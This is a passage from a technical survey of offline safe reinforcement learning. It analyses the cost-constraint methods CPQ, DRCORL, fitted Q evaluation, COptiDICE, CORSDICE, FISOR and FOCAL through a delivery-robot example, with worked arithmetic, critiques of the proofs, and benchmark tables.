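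Finally, the policy is trained to maximise the same filtered quantity, [Q_c(s, a) ≤ κ] × Q_r(s, a), averaged over the states in the log. Xu and colleagues first tried an ordinary Lagrange multiplier with this cost critic, but it worked poorly. The critic's estimates for flagged actions are deliberately inflated, and the inflation spreads to familiar actions that resemble them. A multiplier penalises the policy in proportion to each estimate, while the filter only checks whether the estimate exceeds κ.

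The filter compares future cost with the whole budget, regardless of the cost the robot has already incurred, so a robot that has made 9 contacts may take an action that leads to 8 more. This can satisfy a limit on the average over many runs, but not a limit on each run. Also, in a state where every action has an estimated cost above κ, every action scores 0, so the objective doesn't favor 12 contacts over 40. A log that contains very high-cost runs is likely to contain such states.

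### CQL with its sign reversed

The survey *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024) describes CPQ as an extension of CQL to cost, and the two losses do look alike. Reversing CQL's signs would raise cost estimates on the policy's actions and lower them on the log's. In a table, by the same derivation as for reward, each cost estimate would then change by

α × (μ/π_β − 1)

where μ is the policy's share of the action.

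In the lobby, 19% of logged visits went along the wall. If the new policy always goes that way, μ/π_β is 5.3, and with α = 0.5 the estimated cost of the route rises by 2.1. A route that actually leads to 9 contacts now appears to lead to 11.1 and fails the test, even though its true cost is clear from the log. Xu and colleagues raise this objection.

The formula also makes some cost estimates too low, which is the dangerous direction. Going straight across made up 80% of the log. If the policy goes straight across only 10% of the time, the estimated cost of that action falls by 0.44. CPQ avoids both errors, at least when its detector works, because it raises estimates only for flagged actions and has no term that lowers the others.

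### What the theorems establish

For a critic that is a table, Xu and colleagues derive the estimate exactly. Their Theorem 1 states that

Q̂_c = Q_c + (α/2) × (I − γP)⁻¹ [ν/π_β]

Here Q_c is the true cost, Q̂_c the estimate, and P the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy. As in the bound for CQL, the inverse matrix adds up a quantity over the present step and all later ones. If the episode ends straight after the action, nothing comes later and the matrix drops out. Take a flagged action with a true cost of 3, α = 0.5, a share of 0.9 in ν and a share of 0.02 in the log. The estimate is

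3 + 0.25 × 0.9/0.02 = 3 + 11.25 = 14.25

With κ = 10, the filter blocks an action whose true cost, 3, is well within the budget. This is intended, because a handful of examples is too few to establish that cost.

In longer episodes, the penalty also raises the cost estimates of earlier actions. Suppose a familiar action leads to the state in this example, and the policy then takes the flagged action nine times in ten. With γ = 0.99, the familiar action's estimate rises by about 10, and that increase alone is enough to block the action. The paper claims informally that a suitable α leaves estimates for familiar actions unchanged. By the theorem's formula, this holds only when the policy no longer chooses flagged actions later in the episode.

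Like CQL's formula, the theorem divides by π_β, so it covers the rarely used side passage but not the full-speed dash, which no logged run contains. Handling such absent actions was a large part of the reason for building CPQ, but for them the method depends on the network and the automatic α working well.

There is also a mistake in the proof. To choose an α that lifts every flagged action above κ, Xu and colleagues treat I − γP as a matrix whose entries are all non-negative. Its off-diagonal entries are −γ times a probability, so they are negative or zero. For two states between which the policy always alternates, with γ = 0.99, the matrix is

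| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | −0.99 |
| State 2 | −0.99 | 1 |

The inverse of I − γP equals I + γP + γ²P² + …, which has no negative entries. The conclusion still holds with a different choice of α. Because the sum begins with I, a flagged action's estimate rises by at least (α/2) × ν/π_β, whatever happens later. An α of 2ε × (κ − Q_c) or more is therefore enough, where ε is the largest value of π_β/ν among flagged actions and Q_c is their lowest true cost. In the one-step example this bound is 0.31, so the α of 0.5 was sufficient.

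Theorem 2 states that the policy's *estimated* cost is at or below κ in every logged state, provided that each state has at least one permitted action. The true cost is also below κ if the estimates are never too low. Theorem 1 guarantees this in an idealised tabular setting with known transition probabilities, where the estimate is the true cost plus a non-negative amount. A real log is finite, however, and Theorem 1, unlike the CQL theorem, has no term for the resulting sampling error. If a familiar action has a true cost of 11 and the critic estimates 9, the detector doesn't flag it, the critic adds no penalty, and the filter permits it.

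The other half of Theorem 2 bounds the gap between the policy's estimated reward and the reward of the best safe policy by

4γ/(1 − γ)³ × G × √δ

where δ bounds the critics' training error and G is at least √((1 − γ)/γ). With γ = 0.99, the first factor is nearly four million and G is at least 0.1. A training error of 0.0001 gives a bound of about 4,000. If the reward per step is at most 1, no policy's discounted total can exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative. Bringing it down to 10 would take a training error below one billionth.

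Replacing blocked values with 0 is the most pessimistic choice only if rewards are never negative, which Xu and colleagues assume. If the robot lost a point for every second of delay, a permitted route might be worth −5 while a blocked route counted as 0, so the filter would push the policy towards the actions it was meant to exclude. When all episodes have the same length, adding a large enough constant to every reward removes the problem without changing which policy is best.

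### The torque experiments

The original tests used three simulated robots: Hopper, with one leg; Walker2d, with two; and HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner. The cost at each step was the torque the robot applied to its joints, as a stand-in for wear on its motors, and the discounted total had to stay within 30. For each robot, Xu and colleagues trained one policy to respect this limit and another to maximise reward while ignoring it. Each log held two million samples, half from the safe, low-reward policy and half from the unsafe, high-reward one. Xu and colleagues trained every method for half a million steps and tested it at intervals on ten episodes.

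CPQ kept to the limit and earned more reward than BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag on all three robots. BCQ-Lag's learning curves zigzagged. An older method, which alternates between estimating a policy's cost and improving the policy, diverged on every robot because of large errors on unfamiliar actions. CPQ also adapted to other limits when the team retrained it on the same log. A policy cloned from the safe half of the log can only reproduce the limit used when that half was collected.

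Xu and colleagues report that CPQ's cost was sometimes well below the limit. They attribute this to the detector, which occasionally flagged familiar actions as unfamiliar. The estimated costs of those actions then became far too high, so the policy avoided actions it could have taken within the limit. They suggest better detectors as future work.

This was a favourable test. Torque is part of the action, so the immediate cost of any action is easy to learn, and every step provides an example. A cost based on contact with people would be harder to learn, because contacts are rare and depend on what the people do. In addition, half of the log came from a policy trained to meet the exact limit used in the test.

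CPQ's results on other tasks have been much less even. Liu and colleagues found that it swung between excessive caution and excessive risk. With Chemingui and colleagues' budget of 5, CPQ averaged within budget on five of eight tasks, but its reward was about zero or negative on three of those five. Results also swung between training runs on the same task. On the drone task, CPQ's average cost was 2.35 times the budget, with a standard deviation of 4.08. For three runs with non-negative costs, that means two runs at about zero and one at seven times the budget. Someone who trained CPQ once on this log would probably get a policy that seemed too cautious, but could get a dangerous one, and couldn't tell from the log which they had.

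*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) attributes CPQ's instability to its min-max form, in which the critic minimises its loss while the automatic tuning of α works to increase it. That is plausible, but the hard filter may also contribute. With a cost limit of 10, if an action's cost estimate moves from 9.9 to 10.1, the action's value drops out of the reward critic's target entirely, and it returns only when the estimate falls back below the limit.

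### Taking cost from the upper end of an ensemble

CPQ trains two reward critics and uses the lower of their estimates, which guards against overestimating an action's value. It has only one cost critic, because the lower of two cost estimates would tend to be too low. A more cautious option is to use the mean of several cost critics' estimates plus a multiple of their standard deviation, as Wu and colleagues did in online reinforcement learning.

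Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) apply the same formula to a fixed log in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, published as *Don't Trade Off Safety*. Their method, DRCORL, trains four cost critics and sets the multiple at 2, so estimates of 6, 7, 8 and 9 give 7.5 + 2.2 = 9.7.

DRCORL uses the cost estimate to choose what the policy trains for next. It starts with a margin of 20% on either side of the budget, so for κ = 10 the boundaries are 8 and 12. The policy trains only to increase reward when the estimate is below 8, only to reduce cost when it is above 12, and to do both when it is in between. In the example, the policy would have trained for reward alone if DRCORL had used the mean of 7.5, but with the cautious estimate of 9.7 it also trains to reduce cost. The margins shrink to zero as training goes on.

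Inside the margins, the change that most improves reward may increase cost. Suppose reward rises fastest in the direction (1, 0) and cost falls fastest in the direction (−1, 1). These directions are more than 90 degrees apart, so DRCORL removes from each the part that opposes the other, which leaves (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). It then moves along their average, (0.25, 0.75). A small enough step in that direction raises reward and lowers cost.

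To keep the policy near the log, DRCORL trains a diffusion model, a network that produces realistic actions by gradually removing noise from random ones. A smaller network then learns the policy, with a penalty for departing from the diffusion model's actions. Only the smaller network runs at deployment, so the policy responds quickly. The penalty is a KL divergence, as in the example of fast and slow runs. A policy that copied only the slow half of that log would incur a penalty of 0.69, which a large enough reduction in cost can outweigh. Because the penalty is a weighted term rather than a fixed limit like ξ, it cannot make the problem unsolvable.

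DRCORL raises its cost critics' estimates during training for every action the policy chooses, familiar or not. This goes against the argument behind CPQ, since Xu and colleagues tried to avoid such inflation. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of caution narrows the choice of policies.

They tested DRCORL on four tasks in which a simulated robot must run without exceeding a speed limit, with a cost budget of 10. Each cell gives the normalised reward and then the normalised cost:

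| Robot | BCQ-Lag | BEAR-Lag | CPQ | DRCORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.99 / 8.40 | −1.01 / 0.00 | −1.01 / 0.00 | 0.88 / 0.89 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.06 / 63.94 | 0.95 / 104.45 | 0.71 / 14.70 | 0.86 / 0.00 |
| Hopper | 0.81 / 14.92 | 0.26 / 124.05 | 0.57 / 0.00 | 0.68 / 0.79 |
| Walker2d | 0.80 / 0.07 | 0.76 / 0.80 | 0.08 / 0.96 | 0.74 / 0.30 |

DRCORL is the only one of the four methods that stayed within budget on every task, and it gave up little reward to do so. On Walker2d, however, both simple combinations also stayed within budget and earned slightly more reward. DRCORL also stayed within budgets of 20 and 30.

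The rival methods' scores should be read with some caution, because CPQ's cost on HalfCheetah was 14.7 times the budget here but only 0.74 times the budget in the benchmark of Liu and colleagues, which averages over three budgets. All four tasks also involve the same kind of harm, and speed, like torque, is easy to measure at every step.

Disagreement among an ensemble's critics is only loosely related to how wrong they are. All four critics learn from the same log. If the log contains no contacts at a certain blind corner, all four may estimate the cost of rounding it at 4 when the true cost is 12. The standard deviation is then zero, and the cautious estimate is also 4. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses the highest estimate from four cost critics, and describes this as a heuristic that makes underestimation less likely. DRCORL's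 rule is at least as cautious, since the highest of four numbers never exceeds their mean by more than 1.73 standard deviations. But neither rule gives a probability that the true cost lies below the estimate.

DRCORL's conversion to cost per episode can introduce a further error. Its critics estimate discounted cost, so the program averages their estimates over randomly chosen logged states and multiplies by (1 − γ) times the episode's length. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, the factor is 10. The conversion assumes the logged states are close enough to the states where the policy will start. If the new policy drives the robot into parts of the building that rarely appear in the log, the average accounts for those places only through the critics' predictions.

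Guo and colleagues also prove that the learned policy's cost cannot exceed the behaviour policy's by more than an amount that depends on the KL divergence between the two. With γ = 0.99, a maximum cost of 1 per step and a divergence of 0.01, that amount is at least 1,400, which is far more than the highest possible discounted cost of an episode, 100. Even a tight version of the bound would guarantee the robot's safety only if the people and programs that produced the log had stayed within the budget.

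## COptiDICE and the estimation of a policy's total cost

A cost budget applies to a whole run, so checking it requires the total cost of a policy that nobody has run yet. CPQ compares each action's estimated future cost with the budget instead of estimating this total. DRCORL estimates the total roughly by averaging its critics over random logged states. It can be estimated more carefully by fitting a cost critic to a single fixed policy, or by reweighting the log's entries so that their average cost matches what the new policy would incur.

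### Fitted Q evaluation and a game over the price of cost

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, took the first approach. Their fitted Q evaluation (FQE) holds a policy π fixed and runs a series of ordinary regressions. In each round, every log entry with state s, action a, cost c and next state s′ gets the target

target = c + γ × Q_old(s′, π(s′))

and a new function Q learns to predict these targets from s and a. If the first Q_old is zero everywhere, the first round learns the cost of one step, the second the cost of two steps, and so on. With γ = 0.99, the steps still missing after 460 rounds carry about 1% of the total weight. The average of the last Q over starting states, with π choosing the action, is the estimated total cost.

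An older technique, importance weighting, weights each logged episode by how much more likely it is under the new policy than under the policy that produced the log. If the logged policy chooses evenly between two actions and the new policy chooses them 90% and 10% of the time, each step multiplies the weight by 1.8 or 0.2. The average squared weight then grows by a factor of 1.64 per step and reaches about 3 × 10²¹ after 100 steps, so the estimate depends on a handful of episodes. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) show in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* that this growth is exponential whenever the steps are independent. On a simulated racing car, Le and colleagues found FQE far more accurate than importance weighting and two hybrids of it.

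"Batch Policy Learning under Constraints" uses fitted Q evaluation (FQE) in a game between two players. The first player learns the best policy for the current Lagrange multiplier λ, which is the penalty per unit of cost. The second then adjusts λ using FQE's estimate of that policy's cost. The result is a mixture of all the policies learned so far. Before each run, the robot draws one of them at random and follows it to the end.

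Mixing policies is necessary because a small change in λ can change which policy is best. In the earlier example, the robot took a fast route with 12 contacts when λ was low and a slow one with 6 when it was high. Taking the fast route in two runs out of three gives an average of 10 contacts. Le and colleagues also suggest using FQE estimates to pick the single best policy.

The guarantee rests on a cap B on the price. The game stops when the two players together could gain at most ω by changing their choices. If the mixture were over its limit by v contacts, the multiplier player could charge B × v for them, so B × v cannot exceed the mixture's reward advantage over the best safe policy, plus ω. If that advantage is at most 50 and B is 100, the overshoot is at most half a contact plus ω/100. (The theorem as printed has a looser term here, which never falls below twice the largest cost of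 one step, however large B is.)

That argument assumes exact estimates. The error in estimating cost adds roughly

√γ / (1 − γ)^(3/2) × √β × ε

where ε shrinks as the log grows and β measures how poorly the log covers what policies might do. With γ = 0.99 the first factor is about 1,000, so with β = 4 an error below one contact requires ε below 0.0005. Raising B reduces the overshoot, but the amount of data the theorem requires grows with the fourth power of a quantity that contains B.

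β is also the demanding part. It compares the log with the states and actions that *any* sequence of policies could reach, and it must be finite. A log meets the condition if, for example, its drivers tried every action in every state with some minimum probability and the environment is random enough to spread them around. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, explain why the requirement is so broad: the multiplier's update needs the cost of every policy tried along the way, including ones that stray far from the log. Avoiding these evaluations was one reason why Chemingui and colleagues gave O3SRL its fixed prices.

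Le and colleagues tested the game on two tasks. In a grid with holes in the ice, the learned policy stayed within its limit on falls and did about as well as an online algorithm that ignored the limit. This was an easy case, since a fall also ends the episode before the agent reaches the goal. The car-racing task was harder, because fast driving conflicts with limits on braking and on distance from the centre of the lane. The policy broke the braking limit in the first few rounds and met both limits in later ones.

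### A single ratio for each state and action

COptiDICE, which Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, developed, takes the second approach. It describes a policy by its *stationary distribution* d(s, a), the share of time the policy spends in state s taking action a, with later steps discounted. The policy's average cost per step is the average of c under d. Writing d^D for the same shares in the log, the *correction ratio* is

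w(s, a) = d(s, a) / d^D(s, a)

and the average of w × c over the log equals the new policy's average cost. There is one ratio per state and action, however long the episode, so nothing multiplies up over 100 steps.

Take a robot with two states, a corridor and a lobby. In the corridor it can go straight on, which keeps it there, or turn into the lobby. In the lobby it can only cross, and each step has an even chance of bringing it back to the corridor. A step in the lobby costs 0.2 contacts on average. The logged drivers turned half the time, while the new policy always turns because the parcels are in the lobby. Ignoring discounting and the start of the run, the shares are:

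| State and action | Share in log | Share under new policy | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, straight on | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor, turn | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Lobby, cross | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

The log averages 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 contacts per step, or 10 in a run of 100 steps. Weighting the lobby entries by 1.33 gives 13.3 contacts, which is the new policy's true cost.

COptiDICE chooses the shares d directly and derives the policy afterwards. It solves

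maximise E_d[r] − α × E_log[f(w)] subject to E_d[c] ≤ κ per step

where f is zero at w = 1 and grows as w moves away from it, so that α controls how closely the policy follows the log. The shares must also satisfy a flow condition: the time spent in each state has to match the time spent arriving there. The robot can't claim to turn into the lobby a third of the time and never be in it.

A multiplier λ enforces the cost limit, and a learned number ν(s) for each state enforces the flow condition. With f(w) = ½(w − 1)², the best ratio for given λ and ν is

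w(s, a) = max(0, 1 + e/α), where e = r − λc + γν(s′) − ν(s)

and ν(s′) is averaged over possible next states. The number ν works much like a value function, and e measures how much better an action is than its state's value. With α = 2, an e of 1 gives a ratio of 1.5 and an e of −3 gives 0. What remains is a single minimisation over λ and ν, using only logged actions. Methods like BCQ-Lag have to train a critic, a policy and a multiplier against one another.

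In a table, the probability of an action is its share divided by the total share for its state. If the budget for the two-state robot were 5 contacts, the shares that just meet it would be 0.625 for going straight on, 0.125 for turning and 0.25 for the lobby. In the corridor the robot would then turn with probability 0.125/0.75, or one in six. This division is impractical with continuous actions, so COptiDICE clones the log and weights each entry by w. Ko and colleagues prove that this weighted cloning can fail. They construct a problem with two states and two actions in which the estimated ratios would yield the best policy if the log's true distribution were known, but weighted cloning on a finite sample produces a worse one with constant probability. Their own method includes the policy as a variable in the optimisation, so it doesn't need to extract the policy afterwards.

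### Constraining an upper bound

The average of w × c over a finite log is only an estimate of the policy's cost, so COptiDICE constrains an upper bound on that cost instead. It finds the bound by reweighting the log to make the estimated cost as high as possible. The reweighted log must stay within a KL divergence of ε from the original and still satisfy the flow condition.

A policy with w = 1 everywhere gives a rough idea of the size of this correction if we leave out the flow condition. If one log entry in ten records a contact, the point estimate is 10 contacts per 100 steps. Raising the combined weight of those entries from 10% to 12% gives a divergence of 0.002, and raising it to 15% gives 0.012. COptiDICE would therefore treat the policy as making 12 contacts per 100 steps with ε = 0.002, and 15 with ε = 0.012. If κ is 10, either figure would raise λ.

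The worst reweighting has an exact form, in which each entry's weight is an exponential of its contribution to cost, adjusted for flow. The program can therefore find the bound with one more minimisation. An earlier method, CoinDICE, solves a similar problem but recomputes the ratio w for each reweighting, whereas COptiDICE saves time by keeping w fixed. The CoinDICE paper proves that a suitable ε gives a confidence bound as the log grows. Lee and colleagues do not claim the same proof for COptiDICE and treat ε as a setting to tune.

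The COptiDICE paper tested the algorithm with and without the bound on 10,000 random problems with 50 states and a cost limit of 0.1. When the logs came from a policy with a true cost of 0.09, the version without the bound improved on the log's reward but did not reliably keep to the limit. When they came from a policy with a cost of 0.11, that version and all the baselines far exceeded the limit, and only the version with the bound generally met it. On the smallest logs, the bound reduced reward considerably. The results are averages over all the problems, so some individual policies may have exceeded the limit even where the average met it.

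The pattern was the same on four simulated robots. Although most of the logged episodes met the limit, COptiDICE often exceeded it without the bound. Adding the bound made violations less common, and a larger ε gave more cautious policies. The limits were loose, allowing a violation in 10% of steps for two robots and 30% for the other two.

### When the ratio corrects only the actions

COptiDICE's way of training ν scales poorly to large tasks. Its error term e contains both ν(s) and ν(s′), and the gradients through the two conflict. Later methods use a *semi-gradient* update, which adjusts ν(s) and treats ν(s′) as fixed, much as ordinary critics treat their targets. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, compared SemiDICE, a plain version of this approach, with the unconstrained method that COptiDICE extends. On nine standard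 datasets without costs, SemiDICE earned more reward on eight, including one hopping task where it scored 73.8 against 20.0.

However, Kim and colleagues prove that the semi-gradient does not preserve the flow condition. The ratio it learns compares the new policy's action probabilities with the log's only within each state, so it does not reflect any change in how often the policy visits that state. For the two-state robot, the ratio would be 2 for turning, 0 for going straight on and 1 for crossing the lobby. The lobby entries keep their original weight, so the estimated cost stays at 10 contacts although the true cost is 13.3. If the multiplier is updated from this estimate, the violation goes undetected. Other semi-gradient methods have related faults, but COptiDICE does not, because it keeps the full gradient.

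The fix keeps SemiDICE's ratio for actions and computes a second ratio for states from the flow condition. In the example, the new policy must spend half as much time in the corridor as in the lobby, so it spends 1/3 of its time in the corridor and 2/3 in the lobby. Dividing these shares by the log's even split gives state ratios of 0.67 and 1.33, and multiplying these by the action ratios reproduces the values in the table above. With neural networks, this requires another optimisation and an auxiliary network to reduce the bias from estimating averages with single samples.

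On three simulated robots, the repair cut the typical error in estimated return from 91 to 21, 88 to 26 and 112 to 9. These were estimates of reward. The same formula applies to cost, but costs from rare contacts may be harder to estimate.

The full method, CORSDICE, uses the repaired estimate to set λ. Its average cost was within budget on all 38 tasks of a standard benchmark, while COptiDICE, rerun by the same team, exceeded the budget on 25. This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Kim and colleagues tuned α by random search and report the highest reward among agents that turned out to be safe when run, a selection that someone with only a log could not make. The baselines were given the same amount of tuning. CORSDICE also constrains the point estimate, without the upper bound that had kept COptiDICE within the limit in its own tests. Many of its costs are between 0.97 and 0.99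 of the budget, so a small error in the estimate would be enough to put them over it.

### States and actions missing from the log

Suppose the robot's building also has a loading bay that no logged run entered, and the new policy spends 10 of its 100 steps there. The ratio for the bay is 0.1 divided by 0, which is undefined. An average over the log leaves the bay out, so if the robot makes 8 contacts in the rest of the run, the estimated cost is 8. COptiDICE's upper bound also leaves out the bay, because it can only reweight logged entries. FQE does produce an estimate for the bay, but no data supports it.

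Lee and colleagues point out that without full coverage, COptiDICE solves a smaller problem containing only the logged states and actions, and the solution to that problem never enters the bay. The restriction is sensible, but the cloned network could still enter the bay by mistake. The restriction also limits what the method can learn. When the team built logs with only one action per state, no algorithm improved on the behaviour policy.

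More runs by the same drivers would not help, since they would avoid the bay again. As Chen and colleagues explain, the data can then support only a range for the cost, and the width of that range depends on assumptions from outside the data. If each step in the bay causes at most one contact, the robot's total is between 8 and 18. If it were also known, from a source other than the log, that contacts there happen at most once in five steps, the range would narrow to between 8 and 10, which is within the budget.

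## FISOR, shielding and constraints that hold at every step

Suppose the delivery robot touches nothing on its first run, but on its second it turns onto a ramp at full speed, cannot stop, and pushes a trolley against a waiting person for 20 steps. With 0 contacts in one run and 20 in the other, the robot averages 10 per run and meets its budget. COptiDICE or fitted Q evaluation could estimate this average more accurately, but the robot would still meet its budget.

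The log's cost column is also a poor guide to where the second run went wrong. The mistake was turning onto the ramp, because no action after that could have prevented the contacts. But the turn itself had a cost of zero, and the costs begin only at the first contact. Control engineers handle this with *reachability analysis*, which classifies each state by whether some policy could avoid every violation from then on.

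### States that the robot can keep safe

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, brought this idea to fixed logs with a method called FISOR. It starts from a function h(s) that is positive when a state breaks the rule and zero or negative when it does not. If the robot must stay at least 20 centimetres from people, h can be 20 minus the distance to the nearest person in centimetres. The *feasible value* of a state is then

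V_h(s) = min over policies of ( max over present and future steps of h )

V_h(s) is the largest constraint violation during a run from state s, under the policy that makes this maximum as small as possible. A state is *feasible* if this value is at most zero, and the feasible region is the set of all feasible states. Q_h(s, a) is the same quantity with the first action fixed to a.

Suppose the robot moves at 80 cm per step towards a person standing in a corridor too narrow to swerve in. With each step it can reduce its speed by 20 cm per step, so if it brakes now it covers another 60 + 40 + 20 = 120 cm before it stops. From 150 cm away it stops at 30 cm, which gives V_h = −10, and the state is feasible. From 130 cm it stops at 10 cm, so V_h = 10 and the state is infeasible, although the person is still more than a metre away. Even at 150 cm the robot has to brake at once, because one more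 step at full speed would leave it 70 cm from the person and unable to stop in time.

An ordinary cost critic with a budget of zero would express the same rule in principle, but it would have to be exact. Cost is never negative, so a safe state has a future cost of exactly 0, and a neural network rarely outputs that value. The feasible value passes through zero at the boundary, so a small error matters only for states near the boundary. When Zheng and colleagues used a cost critic to find the feasible region instead, the average normalised reward on eight tasks fell from 0.39 to −0.03, and the cost went over budget on two of them.

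### Learning the boundary from logged actions

The feasible value obeys a variant of the Bellman equation in which a maximum takes the place of the sum:

Q_h(s, a) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × max( h(s), V_h(s′) )

V_h(s′) should be the lowest Q_h among the actions available in s′. A search over all actions would tend to find an unfamiliar one with a falsely low hazard, the opposite error to the false 8 at the doorway. FISOR avoids the search by reversing the weights in implicit Q-learning's expectile. V_h becomes an average over logged actions that gives values below V_h a weight of 0.9 and values above it a weight of 0.1. If half the logged actions in a state have a Q_h of −10 and half have 20, their plain mean is 5, but this expectile is −7, which is close to the minimum of −10.

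The benchmark logs record whether a violation happened, but not how close the agent came to one. FISOR therefore sets h to −1 in safe states and 25 in violating ones, and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* uses the same values. With these values, if half the logged actions in a state are safe for good (−1) and half lead straight to a violation (about 25), the expectile is 1.6, and the state counts as infeasible even though the log contains many safe actions. About 74% of the logged actions in that state must be safe before it counts as feasible. A log of reckless behaviour will therefore tend to make the estimated feasible region too small.

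Other errors make the feasible region too large, so the constraint FISOR learns on these logs is weaker than "no violation at any step". The critic is trained by regression, so it learns the average outcome of an action. With γ = 0.99, an action that has a 3% chance of an immediate violation and is otherwise permanently safe has a value of about −0.23. Negative values count as feasible, and the value stays negative until the chance of violation reaches about 4%. Discounting also shrinks the effect of distant violations, so even a certain violation gives a negative value if it is more than about 325 steps away.

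### Two objectives and a diffusion policy

Inside the feasible region FISOR maximises reward among actions that keep the robot inside. Outside it, where some violation is bound to happen, FISOR ignores reward and makes the violation as mild as it can. The best policy chooses each action in proportion to its share in the log times a weight:

- w = exp(α₁ × (Q_r − V_r)) in a feasible state, if Q_h(s, a) ≤ 0
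- w = 0 in a feasible state, if Q_h(s, a) > 0
- w = exp(−α₂ × (Q_h − V_h)) in an infeasible state

Q_r and V_r come from ordinary implicit Q-learning on reward, and α₁ and α₂ set how selective the policy is. At 150 cm, holding speed probably earns more reward than braking, but its weight is 0, so the robot brakes. At 130 cm, braking still gets the larger weight, because stopping 10 cm from a person is better than hitting them. CPQ's objective does not favor the safer action once every action exceeds the budget. When FISOR's weights in infeasible states were set to zero, the cost went over budget on five of six simulated car tasks, by as much as 6.5 times.

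Neither critic depends on the policy, so nothing in FISOR resembles the struggle between critic, policy and multiplier in BCQ-Lag.

The policy is a diffusion model. If a person stands in the middle of a wide corridor, the log may contain passes on the left and passes on the right. A policy that draws its steering angle from a single bell curve would centre it between the two, on the person, while a diffusion model can represent both. During training, the program adds random noise to a logged action, and the network learns to predict the noise. FISOR multiplies each squared prediction error by w, so actions with a weight of 0 have no influence. Zheng and colleagues prove that a network that minimises this loss exactly will produce actions in the desired proportions, without the second network that earlier guided diffusion methods needed to steer the removal of noise.

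At run time, FISOR generates 16 candidate actions and executes the one with the lowest Q_h. This rule is stricter than FISOR's objective, which allows any candidate with Q_h ≤ 0 and ranks those candidates by reward.

### FISOR's scores

Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on 26 tasks from the DSRL benchmark, a standard collection of logs for simulated robots and cars. They set tight budgets, 10 for the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 5 for the rest, and used the same settings throughout. Each score averages three training runs of 20 episodes each. The cells below give normalised reward and then normalised cost:

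| Tasks | BCQ-Lag | CPQ | COptiDICE | Constrained decision transformer | FISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (9) | 0.38 / 11.38 | 0.02 / 10.58 | 0.29 / 5.94 | 0.50 / 4.31 | 0.30 / 0.35 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (8) | 0.71 / 10.63 | 0.32 / 5.28 | 0.55 / 7.64 | 0.63 / 2.09 | 0.39 / 0.10 |
| MetaDrive (9) | 0.59 / 7.48 | −0.06 / 0.24 | 0.63 / 10.26 | 0.25 / 1.45 | 0.36 / 0.25 |

FISOR was the only method whose average cost was within the cost limit on all 26 tasks. It also had the highest reward of any safe method on 20 of them, but on those tasks it was often the only safe method, or the only other one was CPQ, whose reward was near zero.

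On the other six tasks, FISOR gave up reward that a safe policy could have earned. In a task where a drone must fly fast within limits, the constrained decision transformer earned 0.58 at a cost of 0.30, while FISOR earned 0.30 at a cost of 0.55. With a simulated car, COptiDICE earned 0.92 with no recorded cost, and FISOR earned 0.73. With a swimming robot, FISOR's reward was −0.04, slightly worse than the lowest on record, and its cost was zero because the robot barely swam and so stayed under the speed limit.

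The scores are also weak evidence that FISOR keeps to its constraint at every step. Its cost was zero, to two decimals, on only seven tasks. On one task, where a car pushes a box, the normalised cost was 0.89 with a budget of 10, or nearly nine units of cost per episode, which is safe by the benchmark's definition but a failure by FISOR's own.

### Latent feasibility guidance

FOCAL, the method in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, keeps FISOR's way of finding the feasible region but replaces the diffusion policy with a conditional variational autoencoder, like the one CPQ uses to recognise unfamiliar actions. The decoder turns a state and a random code into an action in one pass, with no denoising steps.

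FISOR reweights logged actions, and FOCAL also shifts them. Let a be the logged action and â the decoder's version of it. In feasible states with a safe logged action, the decoder minimises

‖a − â‖² − λ_r × Q_r(s, â)

and in infeasible states with an unsafe one it minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ_h × Q_h(s, â)

The squared term keeps â close to the logged action, while the second term moves it towards more reward or less hazard. Training skips entries with an unsafe action in a feasible state. It also skips entries where the critics' outputs are inconsistent, with the action rated safe but the state rated infeasible.

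FOCAL drops exponential weights because they magnify errors. With α₁ = 3, overestimating an action's advantage by 1 multiplies its weight by about 20. FOCAL's policy uses only the slope of the critic, and the paper proves that the variance of each update is at most proportional to the variance of the critic's error. When the team put exponential weights back into FOCAL, the cost on two tasks fluctuated more during training and exceeded the limit several times.

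The shift can also turn a safe action into an unsafe target. Setting the derivative of the first loss to zero puts the target at a + (λ_r/2) × the slope of Q_r. Suppose the logged action a has a Q_h of −0.05, the shift is 0.1, and hazard rises by one unit per unit of action in that direction. The target's Q_h is then +0.05, which is on the unsafe side of the boundary. The paper's bound on the target's hazard allows for this.

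FOCAL applies its "latent guidance" at run time by changing the standard deviation of the decoder's codes from the usual 1 to −V_h(s), clipped to lie between 0.1 and 1. Candidate actions therefore vary most in states valued at −1 or lower, and cluster around the decoder's most typical action at the boundary or beyond it. FOCAL draws 16 candidates, discards those with Q_h above zero and executes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If none is left, it executes the one with the lowest Q_h.

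This variable spread stayed within the cost limit on all four tasks, while each of three fixed spreads exceeded it on at least one. Narrowness alone doesn't explain the result, because on the drone task the narrowest fixed spread had a normalised cost of 1.33 and the widest had 0.80.

FOCAL kept its average cost within budget on all 26 tasks in a slightly different selection from the same benchmark. Its reward was higher than FISOR's on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks (0.47 against 0.33) and the Bullet tasks (0.54 against 0.39). On the driving tasks its reward was about the same (0.35 against 0.36), but its cost was higher (0.70 against 0.25). It was also much faster, taking 1.4 seconds per 1,000 steps against about 18.

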